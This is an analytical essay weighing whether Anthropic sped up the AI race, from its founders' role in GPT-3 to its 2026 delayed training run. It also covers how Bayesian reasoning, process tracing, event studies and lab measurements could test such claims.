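The last stage is harder to confirm. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Zarkesh worked inside the company and may have seen a different attitude, or Amodei may have changed his mind over the summer, when, he says, progress sped up alarmingly.

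### If the founders had stayed at OpenAI

Some critics in the safety movement think Anthropic's founders did most of their accelerating before they started the company. Anthropic says that members of its founding team developed scaling laws in 2019 and led the effort to train GPT-3. In her history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao writes that Amodei pressed to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when researchers considered a few dozen chips large-scale. Many colleagues doubted it would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should go as fast as possible but delay releasing the model, to give itself a longer lead.

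It is unclear how much later GPT-3 would have come without Amodei. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever each had their own reasons for backing the plan, so OpenAI would probably have built a very large model anyway, though perhaps a smaller one or a year later. One critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles. Google's behaviour gives this some support. After GPT-3 came out, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged colleagues to pool their computers and train one giant model, but according to Hao, the company's leaders didn't act on the idea until ChatGPT frightened them.

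"A few years" is much longer than the roughly six months that Cottier thought others would have needed to match GPT-3 or find the scaling laws without OpenAI's papers. But the two estimates concern different milestones, and a company can have a capable model for years without turning it into a popular product, as Google did with LaMDA. Neither estimate measures Anthropic's effect, because OpenAI published GPT-3 the year before Anthropic was founded. That work counts towards OpenAI's effect on AI and the personal effect of Anthropic's founders.

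Whether Anthropic sped up the race depends on what its founders would otherwise have done from 2021 onwards. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that they left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some former employees also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei.

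If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have gone on making models bigger, with Microsoft's money and computers and without the distraction of setting up a company. In that case, founding Anthropic slowed AI down at first. They might instead have restrained OpenAI from within, but there isn't much sign that they could have. Hao reports that OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 sooner than Amodei wanted, and that he and others felt Altman had let them think they had a say until it was too late. People who lose arguments like that tend to leave, so perhaps the most realistic baseline is that they would have moved to Google or a different start-up by 2022.

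OpenAI's release dates fit the idea that losing the people who left to start Anthropic slowed it down. GPT-3 came 15 months after GPT-2, and GPT-4 came 34 months after that. But GPT-4 was a far bigger project and would have taken longer with any team. To settle this, we would need to know how much sooner OpenAI would have finished GPT-4 if its former vice president of research and the engineers who left with him had stayed. If they would have saved three months, and competition from Anthropic later sped the field up by two, then Anthropic has delayed AI by a month. Nobody has published an estimate of either number.

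### Pushing the frontier

The simplest of Zarkesh's channels is that Anthropic builds better models than anyone else. The natural baseline is a world without the company, in which its staff, customers and chips are spread among other labs. Suppose Anthropic reaches some ability six weeks before the next lab. If the other labs were otherwise unchanged and had learned nothing from Anthropic, its existence would have brought that ability forward by six weeks.

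Both assumptions are doubtful. Rivals study Claude and copy what works, so without Anthropic they might have taken longer than six weeks. But they would also have had the researchers and computers that Anthropic now uses. Chips are scarce, so other AI companies would presumably have bought most of that computing capacity. We would therefore need to know how good the best rival's model would have been with a share of Anthropic's resources, and we can't learn that from a table of test scores.

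For most of its history, Anthropic wasn't clearly ahead. The commenter who quoted the employee in 2023 suspected that Claude was already better than any publicly available model, but acknowledged that other labs might have had stronger private ones. In October 2024, Anthropic was the first to release a model that could operate a computer by itself, though the early version worked poorly. Zarkesh joined that month to work on this ability. A clumsy first version shows competitors what to build next, but they were all already interested in AI agents. This effect was probably small before 2024 and may have become important since.

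### Chinese developers and the next-best teacher

A Chinese lab that trains its models on Claude's answers could have used answers from OpenAI's or Google's models instead. Anthropic's contribution is therefore only the difference between training on Claude's answers and training on those of the next-best model. If Claude is six weeks ahead of that model, and a lab that trains this way stays a fixed distance behind whichever model it copies, Anthropic has brought Chinese models forward by at most six weeks. The gain might be larger for abilities in which Claude is unusually strong, such as programming.

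If the American security agencies' accusations in September are right, distillation from American models happens on a large scale. We don't know how much worse the Chinese models would be if Claude's share of the copied answers had come from somewhere else.

A follower that catches up faster doesn't change when someone first reaches a milestone. If the milestone is AGI anywhere in the world, and an American lab gets there first, distillation matters only indirectly, for instance if fear of Chinese progress makes American companies hurry or makes politicians unwilling to slow them down. Distillation would directly affect the date of a Chinese AGI. Zarkesh doesn't say which milestone he means, though his worry about the "race" suggests he cares about both.

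### Did rivals respond to Anthropic or to the market?

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's racing pushes others to race, both to superintelligence and "to the top". He points to Amodei's admission that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could have kept some of its influence while putting less pressure on its rivals.

The timing of the rivals' spending suggests that Anthropic did not play a large role in starting the boom. ChatGPT had already set it off by March 2023, when Anthropic had just begun to offer Claude.

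By 2026 Anthropic was a much more serious competitor. Karpf describes it as having had two consecutive profitable quarters and "beating OpenAI at its own game". That success gave its rivals a strong reason to respond, but they would also have seen for themselves that businesses pay well for AI that can program. If Anthropic vanished, those businesses would still want such AI, and whichever lab served them best would put similar pressure on the others.

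Anthropic also brings money into the field. Its stock market debut on 19 November raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). That equals about 11 per cent of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend in 2026. Christiano once guessed that an extra 1 per cent of AI investment brings AGI forward by about three days. At that rate, the whole sum would bring it forward by about a month. But investors would have put much of this money into other AI companies if Anthropic's shares hadn't been on sale. If only a tenth of it was new to the field, AGI would arrive about three days sooner. Christiano's guess was about 2023, so these figures give only a rough sense of scale.

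Zarkesh's claim is about what rivals work on, not how much they spend. He says Anthropic pressed them to focus "singularly" on AI that improves AI. He is worth listening to because he has spoken to many people at other labs since leaving, but in his letter he doesn't name a team that switched to this work or a project that a rival started because of Anthropic. The METR researcher who defended the time-horizon graph says AI companies were already aiming for AI that improves AI. Even if Anthropic made them aim for it sooner, we would still need to know how many months sooner.

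### The chatbot that Anthropic kept to itself

The best-known evidence on the other side is that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude. The company says it trained the model in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began to offer Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

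If Claude had caused the same sensation as ChatGPT, releasing it immediately would have started the boom about six months earlier. Christiano thought that ChatGPT, which came out 15 weeks before GPT-4, brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. At the same rate, starting the boom six months earlier would have brought AGI forward by two to seven weeks. But Anthropic was a little-known start-up and might have sold Claude quietly to software developers, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, in which case hardly anyone would have noticed. The expected effect therefore depends on how likely Claude was to be a hit, which is unknown.

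The baseline matters even more. Holding Claude back delayed AI compared with a world where Anthropic released it in 2022, but not compared with a world without Anthropic, where there would be no Claude to release. Against the second baseline, Anthropic only avoided speeding AI up. A defender of Anthropic can count those weeks as a delay by the company only by arguing that the same people would otherwise have built and launched a chatbot somewhere else, most likely at OpenAI. That is possible, and it would make the decision to leave OpenAI look better than the decision to hold back Claude.

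### Rivals' safety practice and the law

Anthropic could still have slowed AI by making other labs more careful. Amodei says that when people choose Anthropic over another company's job offer, he asks them to tell that company which responsible practice made the difference. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, other companies "almost without fail" take much more interest in the practice. He doesn't name a company or a practice, so outsiders can't check his account.

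A more public case is the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, in which Anthropic promised not to go beyond certain levels of AI capability until it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a year. They may have been following Anthropic, or responding to governments and outside researchers who were asking for such policies. Either way, a promise to stop delays AI only if some company stops because of it, and Anthropic has since weakened its own. According to a photo caption in The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), the company has removed a pledge to halt development if it fails to control the risks. Zarkesh blames competitive pressure for this and other retreats.

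Anthropic's example may have had less influence in September 2026 than the order of events suggests. On 12 September, the company promised outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*), and Amodei called for slower progress. Altman and Musk responded favourably. But six days earlier, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) had quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as hoping for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace". OpenAI's agents had caused the incident that alarmed Amodei, so both companies were probably reacting to it.

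Anthropic's record on regulation is mixed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei described political institutions as very slow. He now wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, which could slow AI considerably. Critics point out that in 2024 Anthropic lobbied against parts of SB 1047, a California safety bill, including enforcement before any harm had happened. Estimating the net effect on timelines would require knowing how long a law would delay AI and how much Anthropic changed its chances of passing. With invented numbers, if a federal law would delay AGI by six months and Anthropic's support makes it five percentage points likelier to pass, the expected delay is about nine days. If Anthropic's lobbying made an earlier law less likely, the expected delay lost as a result has to be subtracted.

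### The delayed training run

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the delay would last at least six weeks and could be extended. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others.

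If Anthropic leads every other lab by less than six weeks, a rival will overtake it during the pause, and the next milestone will slip only by the length of Anthropic's lead. Anthropic can also recover some of the time later, since its stock of chips keeps growing while it waits. In Gan's model, a six-week pause delays a milestone originally 18 months away by about two weeks. Even that may be too high, because Gan assumes that all research stops, while Anthropic has postponed only one training run.

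Moving the researchers could matter more, because many of them will not return to their old work when the run begins. A hundred people are only about 2 per cent of Anthropic's staff of more than 5,000, but they include several senior leaders and come from the teams that build the models. To judge the effect, we would need to know how large those teams are, and Anthropic hasn't said. Alignment work can also speed AI up by making models more useful, as with RLHF.

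Amodei also proposed that a lab should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Over four generations of models, 14-day waits would add at most eight weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add between eight months and a year. The 14-day version would put little burden on Anthropic, and its main value may be to show lawmakers that the rule is workable.

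Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, so investors apparently didn't expect the company to lose its position because of the delay. Rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption may also have affected the price.

Zarkesh gives Anthropic "a great deal of credit" for the delay, the reassigned researchers and the outside evaluators, and calls them meaningful sacrifices. They are real sacrifices compared with what Anthropic would otherwise have done. But as with the chatbot of 2022, postponing a training run does not slow AI development compared with a world without Anthropic, unless other labs do the same.

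### Faster, or worse?

Zarkesh's letter mixes claims about dates with claims about whether Anthropic has done good. They need different evidence.

| Zarkesh's claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Anthropic pushed the frontier | Dates |
| It accelerated China through distillation | Dates of Chinese models; the first AGI only indirectly |
| It pressed OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI | Dates |
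| It delayed a training run and moved researchers to safety | Dates, as a delay, and also value |
| It brought in outside evaluators and published alignment research | Mainly value |
| Its hostility to rivals and China hampered cooperation | Value, and dates if cooperation would have slowed AI |
| Its net impact on the world is hard to justify | Value |

Zarkesh's claim about cooperation may matter most for when AGI arrives, although he doesn't list it among the ways Anthropic accelerated AI. He thinks Anthropic justifies pushing ahead by distrusting everyone else, and that this gives it a reason to keep distrusting them. To use invented numbers, if an agreement between labs would delay AGI by a year, and Anthropic's attitude makes the agreement ten percentage points less likely, the expected acceleration is about five weeks. That is more than the postponed training run is likely to save.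 However, Anthropic has publicly called for such an agreement. Zarkesh says any lab's preferences about how to slow down will partly reflect its commercial interests.

Most of the public dispute is about whether Anthropic has done good or harm, rather than whether it sped AI up. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had tried to show that "it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", and remained true to its vision. Neither statement is about when AGI would arrive without Anthropic. Adler could be right even if the company had delayed AI by a year, provided it had also made the leading models harder to control. If Anthropic had instead brought AI forward by a year but made the other labs much safer, the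 spokesperson could still be right.

Amodei's own reasoning connects the two questions. In September he argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it to advance alignment. He also thought that extra time in 2023 would have been worth little. On that view, any weeks the world lost because Anthropic scaled up early models matter much less than weeks lost just before that point because Anthropic uses Claude to build better versions of Claude. Anthropic would have to make up for those later weeks with safety work that nobody else would have done.

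## What evidence could support or refute a claim of acceleration?

To test an accusation like Zarkesh's, that Anthropic sped up the AI race, we need records that would look different if the accusation were false. Few of the facts people cite in these arguments meet that standard.

### How far evidence should move belief

Evidence supports a claim to the extent that we would be more likely to see it if the claim were true than if it were false. Bayes's rule makes this exact:

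odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

For someone who gives the claim a 50 per cent chance, evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, or about 67 per cent. Evidence that is equally likely either way doesn't change the odds, however striking it is. The launch of a new model a month after a famous warning is usually evidence of this second kind, because labs launch new models every few months anyway.

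A claim's probability also depends on how plausible it was before the evidence. A claim that one blogger brought AGI forward by five years might deserve only a 5 per cent chance at first. Evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false then raises this to just under 10 per cent.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much weight Altman's tweet about Yudkowsky deserves. A chief executive who wants to tease a critic and share out the blame might write such a tweet with probability 0.20 if Yudkowsky's role was large, and 0.15 if it was small. The tweet would then raise the probability that his role was large from 50 per cent to only 57 per cent. Amodei's admission that being ahead accelerates the field was awkward for him, so he would have been much less likely to make it if he thought it false. If the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.05, the admission raises the probability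 that it is true from 50 to 80 per cent. But an acceleration of one day would make his statement true, so the 80 per cent applies only to a very weak claim.

A competitor's blame deserves as much skepticism as a friend's praise. More witnesses strengthen the evidence only if they have independent knowledge. For example, a claim might start at even odds, with each witness's testimony twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Two independent witnesses would then raise its probability to 80 per cent, but if one is repeating the other, it would rise only to 67 per cent.

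### Testimony and documents

Witnesses can say who met whom and what they were thinking at the time, but they are bad at estimating quantities, even about their own work. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February and found that a survey of staff about their use of AI models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size, the way Anthropic had framed the questions, and earlier research showing that answers to such surveys are badly calibrated. In a 2025 experiment by the same organisation, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of them. The programmers believed that the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer with them. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people have probably not become much better at guessing how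 long a job would have taken without them. A founder would find it much harder to estimate how much later a company would have started without a certain essay.

Testimony from the people who supposedly reacted can count against a claim of acceleration. If Thiel had kept no ties to anyone involved and said he had been about to invest in DeepMind before he met its founders, the story of the introduction would be much weaker evidence of acceleration.

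Documents written at the time are free of hindsight. The emails from Musk v. Altman are good evidence of why the founders acted, but schedules are better evidence of timing. Suppose someone claims that ChatGPT made Google launch its chatbot a year early. A Google plan from October 2022 that set the launch for March 2024, followed by a December memo moving it to March 2023 because of ChatGPT, would nearly prove the claim. If the October plan had already set the launch for March 2023, it would nearly refute the claim.

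Such documents seldom become public, and when they do, someone has usually selected what to release. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative. Anthropic said rival developers could use the confidential details to move faster. If that is right, a lab that publishes the best evidence of its own speed also speeds up its rivals.

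### Two tests from process tracing

Political scientists often use process tracing to explain a single event, such as the outbreak of a war. They list the steps in the supposed causal chain and look for the evidence each step should have left. Stephen Van Evera named two of the tests they use. A hoop test looks for evidence that must exist if the claim is true, and a smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would exist only if the claim is true.

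If ChatGPT hurried Google, Google must have moved people to chatbots after November 2022. This is a hoop test, so failing it would be very damaging to the claim, but passing it proves little because companies reorganise for many reasons. The December memo would be a smoking gun. The table shows how each test would change the belief of someone who starts at even odds, again using invented probabilities.

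| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google moved staff to chatbots (hoop) | 0.95 | 0.60 | 61% | 11% |
| Memo moving the launch because of ChatGPT (smoking gun) | 0.20 | 0.01 | 95% | 45% |

Arguments about AI often confuse evidence that a claim requires with evidence that would confirm it. If the 2023 pause letter backfired, the labs must have sped up after it. They did, but they very probably would have even if the letter hadn't backfired, so the speedup is weak evidence that it did. The opposite mistake is to treat a lack of confirming evidence as a refutation, for example by concluding that Yudkowsky had no influence on OpenAI because the founders' published emails don't mention him.

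### Dated series

Figures for investment, hiring, computing power and test scores can show when a trend changed. The claim is weaker if the change began before its supposed cause, or if an equal change occurred in an area the cause could not have affected. For example, if spending on AI chips and ordinary office software had both risen by the same proportion in 2023, ChatGPT would be a poor explanation for either increase.

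It is hard to say when a trend changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI ability began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. METR's time horizons began to grow 40 per cent faster that October. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September, so METR's series fits the claim that the release caused the acceleration, but Epoch AI's index sped up five months too early. Epoch AI says only that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, and the data support little more than that.

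The estimated size of an acceleration can also depend on when it is assumed to have begun. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, quotes two of the company's estimates from the same data series. If the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it changed with the next model, Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The second estimate depends on a jump within two months. Someone testing a claim about a particular event should set the start of the acceleration at that event's date before looking at the data.

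Data series are more useful for ruling explanations out. METR saw Anthropic's internal figures for training compute and was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the company's recent acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Hiring records could similarly rule out a claim that a lab drew talent into the field, but they would have to show where its recruits had worked before, since a researcher who moves from Google to OpenAI was already in the field.

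A strong effect in a few cases may not show up across a whole field for some time. In January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported beating the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, with a simple model and very little computing power. Yet METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found that the public record of algorithmic optimisation as a whole did not yet show appreciable acceleration, and called this "somewhat of a puzzle".

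### When scientists and leaders die

Researchers have isolated the effect of individuals by studying people who died unexpectedly. Such a death removes someone almost at random, because its timing is normally unrelated to how their field or country was doing.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 leading academic scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. It compared their co-authors with similar researchers whose eminent co-author had lived. After the deaths, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. MIT News reported, based on an earlier version of the paper, that the decline began only several years after the death and that projects already under way were unaffected. A study that measured output only one year after the death would therefore have found no effect.

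A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early with similar subfields that had suffered no such loss. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published far fewer articles in those subfields. Articles by everybody else rose by 8.6 per cent on average, and the additional ones were unusually likely to be highly cited. It seems that a star can help colleagues while keeping outsiders away. If something similar is true of AI, counting only what a famous researcher's own group produced would overstate the researcher's effect on the field, and could even get the direction wrong. But both studies count articles, and more articles don't necessarily mean an earlier discovery.

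Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken applied the idea to politics in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005). They found 57 national leaders since the Second World War who had died in office of natural causes or in accidents, and compared each country's economic growth in the years before and after. Growth changed more around these deaths than it would have by chance. They estimated that replacing a leader with one who is one standard deviation better raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. The effect was strong in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints, but not clear in democracies.

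Jones and Olken measured the spread of the changes. Some countries did better after a leader's death and others did worse, so the average change could have been near zero even if individual effects were large. Their method can therefore show that leaders matter without showing the direction of any particular leader's effect, which is the point in dispute for AI labs.

There are also far too few labs. To detect a difference δ between two groups in four studies out of five, at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, a researcher needs roughly

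n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

cases in each group, where σ is the normal spread of outcomes. Suppose the dates at which labs reach some milestone vary by 12 months, and losing a founder delays a lab by two. Then n is about 565 labs with the loss and as many without it. The world has perhaps a dozen that would qualify.

Even a thousand labs would not be enough for a comparison if they all reacted to one another. Mozambique's economic growth has little to do with who governs Norway, so Norway can serve as a comparison. But if OpenAI disappeared, Google would change its plans within a week, and no lab would be unaffected. Founders also leave labs because of quarrels, money or doubts about safety, any of which may itself affect the lab's progress.

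The closest case to a sudden removal came on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. He returned after five days, much too soon to measure any effect. But more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which is useful evidence about what would have happened without OpenAI. It suggests that most of the staff might have kept working together elsewhere.

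### An accidental test at OpenAI

Smaller natural experiments are possible inside a lab. On 7 August 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on it to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that computing power for reinforcement learning, one kind of training, then fell by 59.2 per cent in a week for Astra-class models. It rose by 17.2 per cent for other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the loss.

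These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. That would refute a claim that the restrictions would leave OpenAI's chips idle. The restrictions could still have slowed OpenAI's research, because researchers may learn less from an hour of computing on an older model. The week before was also abnormal, because OpenAI had mostly been using Astra to test new security measures. Still, the episode is a measured case of substitution, which people arguing about replaceability usually have to assume.

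### Share prices

Economists use event studies to measure how a piece of news changes the value of companies. They estimate what a share would have earned that day given the movement of the whole market, and attribute the rest of its return to the news. In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang did this for the release of ChatGPT, ranking American companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could affect. After the release, shares in the more exposed companies earned about 0.4 percentage points a day more than shares in the less exposed ones, or about 4 percentage points over ten trading days at that rate.

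A rise in a company's value can be converted into an estimate of how much sooner investors expect its profits, but the estimate depends heavily on assumptions. If investors discount future profits at a rate r, bringing all of a company's profits forward by δ years multiplies its value by e^(rδ). At a rate of 10 per cent a year, a 4 per cent rise corresponds to nearly five months. But if only a fifth of the company's value depends on AI, that fifth must have risen by 20 per cent, which corresponds to almost two years. Investors might instead have expected the profits to be larger or more certain, with no change in timing.

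Acceleration is hard to infer from share prices because investors learned from ChatGPT's release how good language models already were. That news would have raised prices even if the release had not brought any AI milestone forward. Prices also reflect which companies investors expect to profit. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in value on one day in February 2023 after its chatbot, Bard, made a factual mistake in an advertisement, though the mistake presumably did not delay AGI.

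An event study can at least provide a hoop test, which a claim must pass to remain plausible but which can't confirm it. If a product launch drew a lot of new money into AI, investors should have expected chip makers to sell more chips. If chip makers' shares didn't rise unusually, that would count against the claim, unless investors had anticipated the launch.

### Turning effort into time

Models are the only kind of evidence that estimates the effect measured in months, as Christiano's rule for investment and the models of delayed computing power do. These estimates depend on the models' assumptions, and people can reasonably assume very different things.

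In 2026 Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview made its employees about four times as productive, and that AI would have to help them roughly ten times more than that to double the overall pace of progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response from the AI safety group Redwood Research, offers a guess that speeding up labour fivefold would be enough, and interprets the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eightfold. If overall speed rises as a fixed power of labour speed, each estimate implies a different overall speedup from the same fourfold gain.

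| Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Progress at a fourfold labour speed-up | Extra progress after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 times (Anthropic, roughly) | 1.3 times | 3.6 months |
| 8 times (AI Futures Project) | 1.6 times | 7.0 months |
| 5 times (Redwood Research) | 1.8 times | 9.8 months |

A model loses credibility when it fails on an episode that its makers did not use to build it. METR's autumn assessment, which put Anthropic's progress at 1.9 times its earlier rate, fits the last two rows better than the first. But Anthropic's staff had stronger models by then and might have been working more than four times as fast, so the assessment is not a clean test.

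### Forecasts made in advance

A forecast recorded before an event can't be adjusted to fit the outcome. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Greenblatt seems to have underestimated AI, but the error doesn't show who or what made progress faster, just as AlphaGo's early arrival didn't show how much DeepMind had accelerated computer Go.

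A forecast can look too slow by one measure and too fast by another. *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. Mowshowitz judged on 9 November that events were several months ahead of it. Twelve days later, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared it with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. He calculated that the scenario overstated the length of tasks AI could do with 80 per cent reliability by a factor of 111 at one company and 114 at the other. Both could be right, because Mowshowitz was judging the speed of research and Naam the length of tasks.

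Forecasts are evidence about acceleration only if they come in pairs, with one expected date for a milestone if a lab does something and another if it doesn't. If good forecasters in October 2022 had given the same date for AGI with and without a public chatbot from OpenAI, that would have been evidence against ChatGPT's importance. Only the forecast for the case that actually happens can be checked. A forecaster who gets many of these right has earned some trust on the others, though predicting what will happen and judging what would have happened may be different skills.

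### What the labs now measure

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company measured the first by collecting about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's part in it on a scale from none to fully autonomous. By August Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but none of it was fully autonomous. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised.

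In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day that a human researcher worked. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they had far more computing power. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, reports that agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 per cent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks had changed, so part of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team for three months' access to the best agents. This measures how much they value the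 agents, which doesn't translate directly into speed.

METR came closest to measuring speed directly. It estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times for the period since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so research with vaguer goals may not have sped up as much.

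At 1.9 times the old rate, a year's work puts Anthropic about eleven months ahead of its earlier trend, and AI would account for about nine of those months. These numbers compare Anthropic with itself without AI's help, so they don't by themselves show an acceleration in the sense of A. To find Anthropic's effect on the field, we need to know how the other labs, which have AI agents of their own, would have done without Anthropic. Anthropic could double its speed without changing the date of AGI if OpenAI also doubled its speed and reached AGI first.

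Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that only evidence from inside the companies can. That is true of a single company's speed, but to learn how one company affects another, we would also need information that no published measurement covers: when each lab learned of the other's results, what it had planned before, and what it changed in response.

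### A claim that could fail

Zarkesh says that Anthropic pressed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves AI. As he put it, almost any future event would be compatible with the claim. A version that could turn out to be false might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Milestone | OpenAI has an automated AI researcher, by a definition fixed in advance |
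| Baseline | From January 2025 Anthropic builds models for customers but does not try to automate its own research; other labs react as they would |
| Channel | OpenAI moves people and computing power to automated research because Anthropic is doing it |
| Size | At least three months |
| Refuting observation | OpenAI's plans from before it knew of Anthropic's work already had the same staffing, computing power and target date |

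In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. It says it reached the first goal on time, and it has kept the 2028 target. Meanwhile, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it. If that had pushed OpenAI to go much faster, OpenAI might have moved its dates earlier. It didn't, which counts a little against Zarkesh. But companies don't like to change public targets, OpenAI might have missed its first goal without a rival to chase, and both dates would already reflect any pressure from before the autumn of 2025.

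Internal plans would be a better test, and both sides should agree on what they expect to find before anyone reads them. Suppose they agree on a 0.60 chance that OpenAI's plans show a shift of three months or more in response to Anthropic if the claim is true, and a 0.15 chance if it is false. Finding the shift would then raise a 50 per cent probability that the claim is true to 80 per cent, and not finding it would lower that probability to 32 per cent. Finding the same staffing, computing power and date in the earlier plans would weaken the claim far more. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data, but this question would require access to OpenAI's.
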